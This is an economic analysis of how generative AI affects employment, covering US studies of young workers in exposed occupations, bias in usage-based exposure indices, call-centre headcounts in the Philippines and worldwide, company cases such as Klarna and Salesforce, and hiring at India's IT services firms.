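A firm can shrink its young workforce without dismissing anyone. A hypothetical office employs 1,000 people, 250 of them under 30. Each year 150 people leave and it hires 150 replacements, 100 of them young. AI then allows it to hire 30 fewer young people. After a year it has 12% fewer young workers, because people under 30 still leave or turn 30 at the usual rate, and 3% fewer staff overall. A payroll study of young workers would detect a large effect. A study of benefit claims would find none, because nobody lost a job. In a survey of total employment, the 3% fall would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuation.

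The same arithmetic applies to the American estimates. Workers under 30 hold about a quarter of the jobs, so a fall of 8.2 log points among them lowers total employment by about 2. Dominski and colleagues found a similar fall of 1.89 log points for all workers, but they can't distinguish it from zero because the standard error is 1.45. The same change can therefore be a large effect on young workers and a statistically insignificant one on total employment.

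Unemployment figures can also miss a fall in hiring. The Current Population Survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a school leaver who can't get a first job in a call centre doesn't count as an unemployed customer service representative. If the school leaver instead finds other work, stays in education or stops looking, that doesn't raise the unemployment rate of exposed occupations either.

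To check whether firms were hiring less or dismissing more, Dominski and colleagues linked interviews with the same people in consecutive months. Among workers under 30 without a degree, occupations one standard deviation more exposed took in 1.45 fewer people a month for every 100 already there. Departures did not rise. The linked sample is small and noisy, but the result agrees with the payroll study.

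Employers also change what they ask new recruits to do. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* measured the AI exposure of tasks in 9.4 million American job postings. Average exposure fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. For the period from the third quarter of 2023 onward, the paper attributes 52% of the decline to firms shifting their hiring away from the most exposed jobs, and 39.5% to firms rewriting the same kinds of jobs to contain less exposed work. The rest came from the interaction of the two. At best, employment figures capture only the shift in hiring.

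### Interest rates, remote work and the end of the hiring boom

Other economic changes happened around the time of ChatGPT's release. Employers had hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, interest rates then rose faster than they had in decades, and technology companies began to shrink in late 2022. If these changes hit young office workers harder than other people, comparing workers by exposure score would make the effects look like they came from AI. A Brookings review of the research cites a study in which job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but this began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

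Interest rates explain the beginning of the decline better than its continuation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they controlled for exposure to rate increases, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. The end of the pandemic boom is a similarly incomplete explanation. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, and they then fell below it.

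Hiring of young people has also been weak in general. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) points to a slowdown in seasonal jobs for teenagers, in sectors that AI barely affects. This weakness explains why many young people are struggling to find work, but not why those in exposed occupations have fallen behind others of the same age.

Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. Jobs that AI can help with can often be done from home, and training a beginner is harder when the experienced staff are elsewhere. Dominski and colleagues cite research by Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, who estimate that remote work accounts for about two thirds of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Another study they cite found that the effect of AI exposure falls to about zero after controlling for remote work.

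Dominski and colleagues tested these explanations on their own estimate for workers under 30. The table shows how it changed.

| Test | Change in number of workers under 30, log points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −8.20 | 1.92 |
| Same comparison before generative AI | −0.70 | 2.06 |
| Leave out computer and mathematical occupations | −8.45 | 2.00 |
| Adjust for industry | −6.57 | 2.18 |
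| Compare only occupations in the same broad group | −9.72 | 3.27 |
| Hold the change in remote work constant | −7.60 | 1.99 |
| Hold both the amount and the change in remote work constant | −4.70 | 2.79 |

The technology slump doesn't explain the decline, which remains when computer occupations are removed. Remote work might account for up to half of it. The most demanding remote-work tests have larger standard errors, because exposure and remote work overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate. Firms may also allow more remote work because of AI, in which case holding remote work constant would remove part of AI's effect.

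The results depend little on the new index. Dominski and colleagues repeated the analysis with two sets of scores from 2023, Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and Felten and colleagues' index for language models. The estimates were −10.30 with the first and −9.24 with the second. Both sets of scores existed before the decline, so they can't have been fitted to it. The 2023 scores and an index updated for each generation of AI have worked about equally well for identifying the occupations where young workers' employment would fall. The 2023 scores didn't indicate that older workers in the same occupations would be largely unaffected.

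### When the index reflects who uses the product

Scores built from chatbot records also reflect how many people in an occupation use a particular company's product, as well as how much of the occupation's work AI can do, as *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows. Computer and mathematical workers account for 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer product and 52% of Claude's business traffic, but only 3.4% of American jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations.

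Yin and Ogut express the problem in a formula:

measured exposure = ψ × true exposure + task selection + noise

where ψ is an occupation's share of conversations divided by its share of employment. Task selection is the part that arises because the tasks people bring to the product differ from the tasks they do at work. Suppose AI can do 40% of the work in each of two occupations. If ψ is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the platform's data give them scores of 0.8 and 0.2. If employment in the first then falls because of a technology slump, a regression will treat the fall as evidence that exposure costs jobs. Collecting more conversations doesn't help, since they come from the same unrepresentative group of users.

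Yin and Ogut ran the same standard difference-in-differences study with conversation data from different sources. They used 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, for 2015 to 2024, and compared employment before and after ChatGPT's release. The choice of platform data changed the estimated effect on employment by a factor of 1.9. Estimates also varied between data releases from the same company. An extra standard deviation of exposure was estimated to lower employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest data from Claude's consumer product and by 0.22 points with the latest.

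Estimates based on consumer use of Claude pointed to job losses, while those based on firms' API requests pointed to gains. Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to who uses each channel, because Anthropic classifies both kinds of traffic with the same software. Firms' software also uses Claude for different tasks than people do in a chat window, which could also explain the difference. The positive estimates were not statistically significant, so the opposite results are better evidence that the method is unstable than that business use of AI creates jobs.

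Yin and Ogut then corrected for the mismatch by dividing each occupation's score by ψ. This division replaces the occupation's share of conversations with its share of the workforce. The figures in the table are in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

| Exposure data | Outcome | Original | Reweighted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Employment, 2015 to 2024 | −0.139 | −0.010 | 93% |
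| Microsoft Copilot | Employment, 2015 to 2024 | −0.191 | −0.110 | 42% |
| Anthropic's index | Officially projected job growth, 2024 to 2034 | −0.70 | −0.38 | 45% |

After the correction, Anthropic's index shows no statistically detectable effect on employment, while Copilot's estimate remains significant. The formula predicts a smaller change for Copilot because its users resemble the workforce more closely. Yin and Ogut treat the original and corrected figures as the two ends of a range that contains the true effect. This holds only if the tasks people use the platform for are skewed in the same direction as users' occupations, which no existing data can confirm.

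The correction has its own weaknesses, including a bias towards large occupations. Before reweighting, the top-ranked occupations included statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. Afterwards they were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. The number of cashiers doesn't affect how well AI can do their work, so some of the 93% reduction may come from replacing one distortion with another. Yin and Ogut also describe Anthropic's index as weighted by conversation shares, but use beyond its 100-use threshold doesn't increase a task's weight. This limits the influence of heavy users such as programmers, though tasks in occupations with few Claude users are still less likely to reach the threshold.

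The choice of ranking matters for policy. Yin and Ogut simulated a $10 billion retraining fund and found that a ranking weighted by platform use would send 39% of the money to occupations that aren't exposed under a workforce-weighted ranking.

The main findings on young workers still stand despite this criticism, because the central estimates in both studies hold up with scores that don't depend on usage records. The criticism does weaken Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that employment fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, since they identified those uses from usage records. It may also help explain an exception in Hartley and colleagues' results. When they replaced the 2023 ratings with Anthropic's index, postings fell by a statistically significant 11% for every ten points of predicted adoption. They suspect that firms under pressure to cut costs turn to AI sooner, but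 the index gives extra weight to programmers, so it may also have picked up the technology slump.

The last row of the table concerns a link that Anthropic has used to support its index, between higher observed exposure and slower growth in BLS projections. Each additional ten percentage points of coverage goes with 0.6 points less projected growth from 2024 to 2034. Eloundou and colleagues' scores alone show no such link, so adding usage data appeared to make the index better at predicting where jobs will be lost. Yin and Ogut's correction removes nearly half of the link.

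The link can even reverse with other data sources. When Yin and Ogut used conversation shares directly, projected growth was 1.50 points lower per standard deviation of Copilot share but 1.74 points higher per standard deviation of ChatGPT share. These shares aren't comparable to Anthropic's full index because they don't account for what AI can do. But in the worker survey by Bick and colleagues, occupations with more AI users are also projected to grow faster, by 1.67 points per standard deviation.

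Official projections are a questionable test of exposure scores because BLS consults those scores when it decides where AI might change its projections. Anthropic's researchers also note that the bureau's past projections got the direction right but added little to what extending earlier trends would have predicted.

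## What has happened in call centres and back offices?

Call-centre employment has fallen worldwide since the end of 2023, but it is still growing in the Philippines, the largest supplier of outsourced phone support. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at the Federal Reserve that some kinds of jobs were "totally, totally gone", with customer support as the clearest example. Neither employment trend fits that prediction, and in May 2026 Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about the pace and extent of job losses from AI, according to Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

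Most indices also place the occupation Altman picked near the top. Anthropic puts Claude's coverage of a customer service representative's work at 70%, and the Brookings Institution has estimated that 86% of the occupation's tasks have high automation potential. If high exposure quickly led to displacement, call centres should be among the first workplaces affected.

### Headcounts in the Philippines and elsewhere

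Contact centres and business process firms in the Philippines employed 1.68 million people in 2025, over 60,000 more than in 2024. Their trade association expects about 1.73 million in 2026, according to Quiambao (2026), in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*. These figures combine call centres with back offices, so growth in phone support could hide a fall in claims processing or payroll work.

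IBPAP is less optimistic about the wider industry, which includes IT services. In its 2022 roadmap, it forecast 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. In July 2026 it lowered these figures to 1.85 to 2.14 million workers and $43.3 to $50.5 billion. The industry had about 1.9 million workers in 2025, and IBPAP expects 1.96 million at the end of 2026, so the bottom of the range would mean losing about 110,000 jobs in the following two years. IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, attributed the lower forecasts to AI adoption, changes in what clients buy and stronger competition from other countries.

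Economist J.C. Punongbayan argues in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the cut partly corrects an overly ambitious target. Reaching 2.5 million would have required growth of about 9.6% a year from 2025. Even in 2023, employment grew by only 8.2%, according to Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (2026). The new best case requires about 4% a year, close to the 3.7% reported for 2025.

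IBPAP also cut its revenue and job targets by nearly the same proportion, 14% in the best case and about 26% in the worst. These cuts are compatible with weaker demand, with AI, or with both. Weaker demand would lower revenue and jobs together. AI would lower jobs more than revenue if outsourcing firms kept the savings, but competition may force them to pass the savings on to clients through lower prices, and revenue would then fall along with jobs.

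Revenue is growing somewhat faster than employment. Ammachchi reports revenue growth of 5% and employment growth of 4.4% for 2025, and a forecast of 5.3% and 3.6% for 2026. Ammachchi attributes the gap mainly to automation and to clients that pay for results instead of hours, but ordinary price increases could also produce a gap of this size.

Headcounts may lag behind job losses, because Philippine employers can suspend workers for up to six months without dismissing them, an arrangement known as "floating status". If the industry's count includes suspended workers, these losses will appear in it months late. The American call-centre operator TTEC has allegedly suspended at least 1,500 people this way, and former employees say that the telecommunications company Verizon had ended its contract with TTEC. A lost contract is weak evidence that AI replaced the workers, since the client may have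 moved the work to another supplier. Other operators are expanding. Concentrix, one of the largest, has announced a site in Quezon City that it expects to create 4,000 jobs.

The worldwide picture is worse. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, puts global call-centre headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, but in no earlier quarter since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing.

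Growth in the Philippines is compatible with these figures. The analyst firm Cavell estimates that the world had 15.3 million contact-centre agents in 2025, so a 5.3% fall would be more than 800,000 jobs, many times what the Philippines added in a year. The Philippines may also be better protected than other countries because it specialises in voice calls. A Filipino worker quoted by Hiru News said that his company's AI assistant now resolves some issues before they reach a live agent, and that he had heard of people losing their jobs, especially in chat support.

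India's call centres and back offices are harder to track because Nasscom does not count their workers separately. The large international operators have mostly talked about savings. TP, which runs call centres around the world, aims to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The chief executive of TaskUs, a competitor, has said AI agents could lower the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%. Neither figure can be converted directly into job losses, because operators can also save on offices, recruitment and training.

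### What Salesforce and Klarna cut

The most cited example of AI replacing support staff is Salesforce, an American maker of business software. In a podcast released at the end of August 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its support headcount from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads." Salesforce had more than 76,400 employees in total in January 2025, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*.

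Salesforce later gave milder accounts. KTVU's *Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO Marc Benioff says* reported a spokesperson's statement that the company's AI product, Agentforce, had reduced the number of support cases, so the company no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. The spokesperson said it had also moved "hundreds of employees" into other work, such as sales. In April 2026, LatestLY reported that the company had since described the 4,000 roles as part of a planned redeployment, mostly from support to sales.

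The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because hundreds of transfers would leave most of the 4,000 unexplained. The difference matters less for support work, because in both accounts Salesforce employs fewer people to answer customers and credits AI. That would be displacement even if every person had found another job in the company. But Salesforce sells the software it credits, so it has a reason to attribute as much of the cut as possible to AI.

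Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later lender, launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in February 2024. The company said the assistant did the work of 700 agents and cut the average time to resolve a query from 11 minutes to two. Klarna also stopped hiring for more than a year, and its workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality" and that customers must always be able to reach a person. In September he told Reuters that Klarna "probably over indexed" on cutting costs with AI (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025).

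This was a small change, although news reports treated it as a return to human agents. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that Klarna had taken on two freelance agents for a pilot in which people choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. The company still did not replace employees who left and described itself as "very much still AI-first". Klarna had given up the idea that customers could do without human agents, but AI still answered most customers. By November 2025 Klarna estimated that its assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). At the end of that year Klarna reported 49% fewer employees than at the end of 2022 and 104% more revenue.

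AI doesn't account for all of Klarna's savings. Fintech Takes points out that the company's spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, and then to $203 million in 2024. The larger fall came before the assistant launched. In the third quarter of 2025, spending rose to $50 million, from $42 million a year earlier, but Klarna had 32% more active users, so the cost per user fell by about 10%.

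Klarna's own headcount is also a poor measure of the effect on call-centre workers. The company outsourced much of its support to "the few thousand human agents" that Siemiatkowski hoped the pilot would eventually replace, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. When the assistant takes over a query, this mainly reduces hours at Klarna's suppliers, whose headcounts cover work for many clients.

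### Trials with human agents

Controlled studies, which compare agents with and without an AI tool, are better evidence of its effect on their work than company statements. The best-known study, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, covered more than 5,000 agents who provided technical support to businesses. An assistant built on an OpenAI model suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues say the tool helped novices work like top performers.

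The study appeared in a journal in 2025 but first circulated in 2023, so the tool it examined is several generations old. The study measured what employed agents got done, which leaves open whether the company then needed fewer of them.

A newer trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, run in early 2024, found a similar pattern among weaker agents but a drawback among the best. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned an AI assistant to agents who handle returns, refunds and repairs. At the start of a chat, it drafted a diagnosis and a solution, which agents could use, change or ignore. Chats became shorter and customers' ratings rose, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

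Agents with the lowest ratings before the trial gained most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers had to come back for more help. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted these agents' routines. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent more time away from a given chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. Blind trust in its suggestions is an unlikely cause, because top performers used it less than others did.

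In these trials, a person still answered every customer. Another trial at Alibaba tested an AI agent that handles chats alone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, followed 647 workers. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 of them supervised the agent while still answering other customers themselves. The agent took only standardised queries, about 6% of all chats. If a worker or a monitoring algorithm interrupted it, the worker finished the chat.

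The table compares the AI agent's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish. Ratings run from one to five.

| How the AI's chat ended | Share of its chats | Duration | Rating | Customers who returned within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Algorithm found the issue too hard for AI | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
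| Worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points, weak evidence |
| Algorithm detected an upset customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6 points |

Chats that the AI agent finished alone took about a third of the usual time, and the problem was no more likely to recur, but customers rated these chats lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the way the AI communicates. Only 17% of chats received a rating, so the scores reflect only the customers who responded.

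When AI fails to resolve a problem, the customer loses time starting over with a person. The loss is greatest when the customer is already angry. The algorithm usually detected frustration late in the chat, and workers who then took over replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and showed less initiative than in other chats they took over from the AI. They may have thought they could do little to help by then.

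Workers with the AI agent also did slightly better on chats in which it played no part. These chats became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. Across all chats, average duration fell by 3.2%, with no clear change in quality. That saving is far too small to replace a call centre's staff. Alibaba nevertheless gave the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

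In Alibaba's trial, the AI agent could attempt 6% of chats and finished 35% of those, or about 2% of the total. Klarna says that its assistant handles two thirds of customer inquiries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Klarna counts all inquiries, while Alibaba's trial included only those that an older chatbot couldn't resolve. The trial dates from August 2024, and today's models would probably finish a much larger share, but the trial doesn't show how much larger. It also involved only text, so it doesn't show how well AI handles phone calls, which make up much of the work in the Philippines.

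### How much demand would have to grow

If the 15% productivity gain from the Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond study applied to a whole call centre and the number of queries stayed the same, the centre could manage with 13% fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). But lower prices could bring in more work. If labour is the only cost and the centre passes on the whole saving, its price also falls by 13%. As in the earlier example of a centre with 100 agents, the effect on jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, with headcount here changing by a factor of 1.15^(ε − 1).

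Call centres also pay for offices, software and managers, and the cost of these per query need not fall when agents work faster. The last column of the table uses an invented figure of 60% for the share of the price that goes to agents' wages. With that share, the price falls by only about 8%.

| ε | Change in headcount, wages the only cost | Change in headcount, wages 60% of the price |
|---|---|---|
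| 0 | −13% | −13% |
| 0.5 | −7% | −9% |
| 1 | 0% | −6% |
| 1.5 | +7% | −2% |

When wages make up 60% of the price, the price elasticity of demand (ε) must exceed about 1.7 for the centre to need more agents than before. The threshold is higher if the centre keeps part of the saving as profit.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, believes that demand is this responsive. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes him calling the growth of Philippine call centres "Jevons paradox in action". The paradox is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use. Slok argues that companies buy more customer service when it gets cheaper because they can serve more customers through more channels.

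The argument is weaker for customer service, because callers rarely pay for it and the number of people with a wrong bill doesn't depend on what an agent costs. Clients may respond to a lower price by offering longer hours or more languages, but only up to a point. Demand for one country's call centres is probably much more elastic than demand for call centres in general, because a cheaper supplier can take work from competitors and from clients' own staff. Productivity gains could therefore raise employment in Manila while lowering it worldwide. The headcounts fit this pattern, though it could have other causes.

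More demand protects jobs only if people answer the additional queries. If AI resolved 20% of queries alone and made agents 15% faster at the rest, a centre would need 30% fewer agents. The number of queries would have to grow by 44% to keep all the original agents busy.

The price of AI limits how much companies can save by automating customer service. Gartner, a research firm, predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer issue it resolves, more than many offshore agents cost consumer companies today. If that is right, AI will take longer to replace call centre agents in the Philippines than in the United States, because Philippine labour is cheaper. The forecast could be too high if inexpensive models become good enough for routine queries.

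### Offshoring and the jobs that never existed

An industry's headcount depends on how much work arrives and how much each worker gets done, so very different effects of AI can produce the same total. Employment in Philippine contact centres and business process firms grew by about 3.7% in 2025. All three invented cases in the table produce that growth and end with 1.68 million workers.

| Growth in work | Rise in output per worker due to AI | Jobs needed for the same work without AI | Shortfall |
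|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 0% | 1.68 million | 0 |
| 8.9% | 5% | 1.76 million | 84,000 |
| 19.3% | 15% | 1.93 million | 252,000 |

Even the shortfall column doesn't measure displacement, because some of the additional work might not have existed without the lower prices that AI made possible. To estimate what hiring would have been without AI, researchers need a comparison group, such as similar centres that adopted AI later, or detailed data on how much work each centre handled.

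Cavell's model projects that the number of agents worldwide will rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, about 1.9 million fewer than without automation. That is growth of 10% over four years instead of 22%. The result depends on Cavell's assumptions about demand, and the projected growth fits poorly with the eight quarters of decline that Revelio Labs has recorded.

Slok also cites falling unemployment as evidence against displacement. The rate fell in the Philippines from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026, and in India from around 7% to 6%. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and outsourcing employs a small part of either country's workforce, so a call centre could stop recruiting without visibly affecting the national rate.

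Offshoring could explain much of the decline in rich countries. Filipino call-centre workers earn roughly $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the United States. When an American company moves its support to Manila, it cuts American jobs in a highly exposed occupation, which looks like displacement by AI in American data. Offshoring could therefore account for part of the earlier finding that customer service representatives make up about a quarter of the estimated fall in employment among American workers under 30.

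AI may itself encourage offshoring. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggests that tools which bridge language differences make it easier to hire abroad. Earlier research by Brynjolfsson found that automatically translating eBay listings raised exports on the site by 17.5%. If Harrington is right, American agents would be losing their jobs because AI makes Filipino agents easier to employ, which neither "automation" nor "offshoring" describes well.

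Offshoring alone can't explain the global decline, because moving a job from Ohio to Manila leaves the world total unchanged. It also can't explain why call centres in middle-income countries have fallen behind other office work there, since work arriving from rich countries should have had the opposite effect. Better self-service websites or a return to normal after the pandemic may explain some of the decline, but the timing and the contrast with other office jobs make AI a likely contributor, though its share is unknown. US bills against offshore call centres may also lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines before any law passes.

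*Voices of change* (2026) offers some evidence of how AI changes the work of agents who remain. It draws on more than 60 interviews with workers, managers, unions and business associations in call centres and three other exposed fields across five Latin American countries. Adoption was still limited, and the study found changed tasks and pressure to work faster more often than outright replacement. Interviews with people in these industries can easily miss people who were never hired.

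The outlook for newcomers may be worse than the totals indicate. According to Manila Bulletin (2025), the World Bank judges that the Philippines faces a higher risk of displacement than its income level would suggest, partly because more than 40% of its jobs consist of routine tasks. Call centres have long been a way into office work there and in other developing countries. Punongbayan worries that if AI handles the simple queries that recruits learn from, firms will demand experience that new workers have no way to gain. Among call-centre workers in middle-income countries who change jobs, only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, or software and data work, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

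## What has happened in India's IT services firms?

India's largest IT services firms have kept most of their staff, but their workforces have almost stopped growing, and many clients want to pay less for the same work. These firms are a more direct test of exposure scores than call centres because they mainly sell programming, testing and software maintenance, and programming ranks first in records of AI use.

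### Headcounts since the cuts at TCS

In 2025 Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of these firms, decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people, according to *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (Business Standard, 2026). *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts as clients demand more* (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, 2026) puts the cuts at more than 12,000. The higher figure may include people who resigned and were not replaced. No other Indian IT services firm has announced mass layoffs since generative AI arrived.

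Headcount growth then picked up, probably because TCS's layoffs had held it down in 2025. The top five firms (TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra) added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. If all the layoffs fell within those months of 2025, the five firms would otherwise have added about 15,000 to 23,000 people, depending on which layoff figure is right. So hiring was probably no weaker in 2025 than in 2026. The five firms employ more than a million people, so the 2026 increase was at most 1.6%.

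The low point came in late 2025. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) cites a press count in which the top IT firms added a net 17 employees between April and December 2025. If that count covers the same five firms, their headcount fell by about 3,000 from October to December.

The table covers July to September 2026. Its revenue and margin figures come from Dhruvaraj (2026), *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*. Revenue growth is year on year and excludes currency effects.

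| Firm | Change in headcount | Revenue growth | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | +4,258 | 2.8% | 24% |
| Infosys | +4,480 | 1.5% | 21% |
| HCLTech | Rose | 2.6% | 18.2% |
| Wipro | Fell sharply | 0.6% | 16.5% |
| Tech Mahindra | +1,928 | 7.2% | 14.8% |

Wipro was the only one of the five whose headcount fell, and it also had the weakest revenue growth, so a lack of work could explain the decline as well as AI could. Headcount changes over a single quarter can also be misleading. Infosys added 4,480 employees in three months but only 551 over the year to September, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). Tech Mahindra's gain followed a loss of 863 employees the quarter before, which Free Press Journal's *Tech Mahindra Workforce Falls By 863 Employees In Q1* links to the firm's focus on margins.

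HCLTech's workforce shrank by 3,292 people between April and June while its profit rose 20.3% and its revenue 13.9%, according to ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026). Those growth figures are in rupees. In dollars, revenue at the four largest firms grew by only 1 to 3% that quarter, according to Ishwarbharath and colleagues, so most of HCLTech's revenue growth came from a weaker rupee rather than from fewer people doing much more work.

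Headcount is an imperfect measure of how much work people do for clients, because it includes employees who are not assigned to a paying client, known as the "bench", and excludes subcontractors. TCS's chief financial officer said the company had increased both its bench and its use of subcontractors. Business Standard attributes the rise in subcontracting partly to tougher American visa policies, which push firms to hire locally in the United States.

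### Why staffing firms count a fall

Staffing firms describe a worse market than the company reports do. Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language news outlet, cites data from the staffing firm Xpheno showing that headcount at major technology companies fell by 3% in 2026. Active technology job openings were at a 28-month low in June, according to Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026).

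The figures differ partly because Xpheno's covers only IT and engineering staff, while a company's headcount also includes payroll clerks, call-centre agents and salespeople. This can't explain the whole difference. If IT and engineering staff were 70% of a workforce of one million, a 3% fall would be 21,000 people, and the firms would have had to add about 37,000 other staff to end up with a gain of 16,055. The two counts probably also cover different companies and months.

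Recruiters may also see a different part of the market, because large IT firms hire graduates straight from engineering colleges, while staffing firms probably deal more with experienced people. Graduates, known in the industry as freshers, made up 60 to 65% of the net increase at the top firms, according to the research firm UnearthInsight. Infosys took on 8,000 freshers in six months and plans 20,000 for the year, and TCS expects 25,000. A firm that recruits freshers while letting experienced staff go can increase its headcount even though the market for experienced staff is shrinking.

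Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, describes this happening. She told Business Standard that firms are hiring fewer replacements than they are laying off, especially among people with five to 12 years' experience in four kinds of work:

- application maintenance, which means keeping a client's existing software running and fixing faults
- manual testing, in which a person works through a program looking for errors
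- infrastructure support, such as looking after servers and networks
- the first two levels of technical support, known as L1 and L2, which handle routine requests before specialists see them

Sharma says that AI is reducing the need for this routine work. Hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall is down 3%. People who lose routine jobs often lack the skills for the specialised ones. A staffing firm has a commercial interest in clients worrying about skills, but managers at the IT firms say similar things. The Daily Brief's *Has AI broken the Indian IT model* quotes HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, telling analysts that productivity gains had "released" a good number of people. He said not all of them could easily move to other work, because automation was meeting some of the demand for entry-level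 skills.

The four kinds of work fit the pattern of early automation described above. Their inputs are digital, and someone can usually check the result quickly, for example by testing whether a reset password works. An index that gives each occupation a single score can't separate these tasks from the rest of the occupation. For example, "software developer" covers both the person who patches a 20-year-old billing system and the person who designs its replacement.

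Sharma reports the heaviest losses among people who are probably in their late twenties and thirties, whereas in the American studies employment fell among workers in their early twenties and held steady among experienced workers. One possible reason is that a new graduate in India costs much less than someone with ten years' experience, so if AI makes new graduates nearly as productive as their seniors at maintenance work, the firm saves more by cutting the experienced worker.

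### Thirteen firms before and after ChatGPT

*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* tests whether more exposed firms cut back more. The economist behind it scored each of 13 listed firms by a weighted average of Eloundou and colleagues' occupational ratings across the firm's lines of business. Firms that sell engineering research and development score low. The test covers the years from 2010 to 2025 and, in simplified form, estimates

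net hiring = firm effect + year effect + β × exposure × (1 after 2022, otherwise 0) + error

Net hiring is the yearly change in a firm's headcount after departures. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as one company always growing faster than the others. The year effect removes anything that affects all 13 firms equally, such as a pandemic. β is then how much more net hiring changed after 2022 at a firm whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. The panel has 180 yearly observations, but net hiring can't be calculated for each firm's first year, which leaves 167.

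Judging by the raw figures, the effect appears large. Headcount at high-exposure firms grew 8.3% a year before 2022 and 3.1% after, while growth at low-exposure firms stayed near 7.7%. A firm with 100,000 employees would grow to about 127,000 in three years at the earlier rate and 110,000 at the later one.

The regression is much less clear. For the full panel, β is −0.004, or about 0.4 percentage points less net hiring a year for each standard deviation of exposure, which can't be distinguished from zero. On the observations with better data, β is −0.039, about ten times as large, and statistically significant. Some headcounts in the panel are the economist's estimates, which tend to smooth out sudden changes and would hide a real slowdown. That is a reason to trust the second result more. If the high- and low-exposure groups were two standard deviations apart, the raw figures would imply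 a β of about −0.025, between the two regression results.

But 13 firms is a small sample for this method, and standard errors calculated from so few firms tend to be too small. The better data cover even fewer firms. The comparison group is also a problem, because engineering firms and IT services firms have different clients. If American banks cut their software budgets after the pandemic while spending on engineering held up, the exposed firms would slow down even if AI had no effect. The panel also ends before TCS made its cuts.

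The economist interprets the results as AI augmenting workers rather than displacing them, partly because revenue per worker rose more at exposed firms (β = 0.075, also imprecise). But AI that helps a firm's existing workers can still lead the firm to hire fewer new ones.

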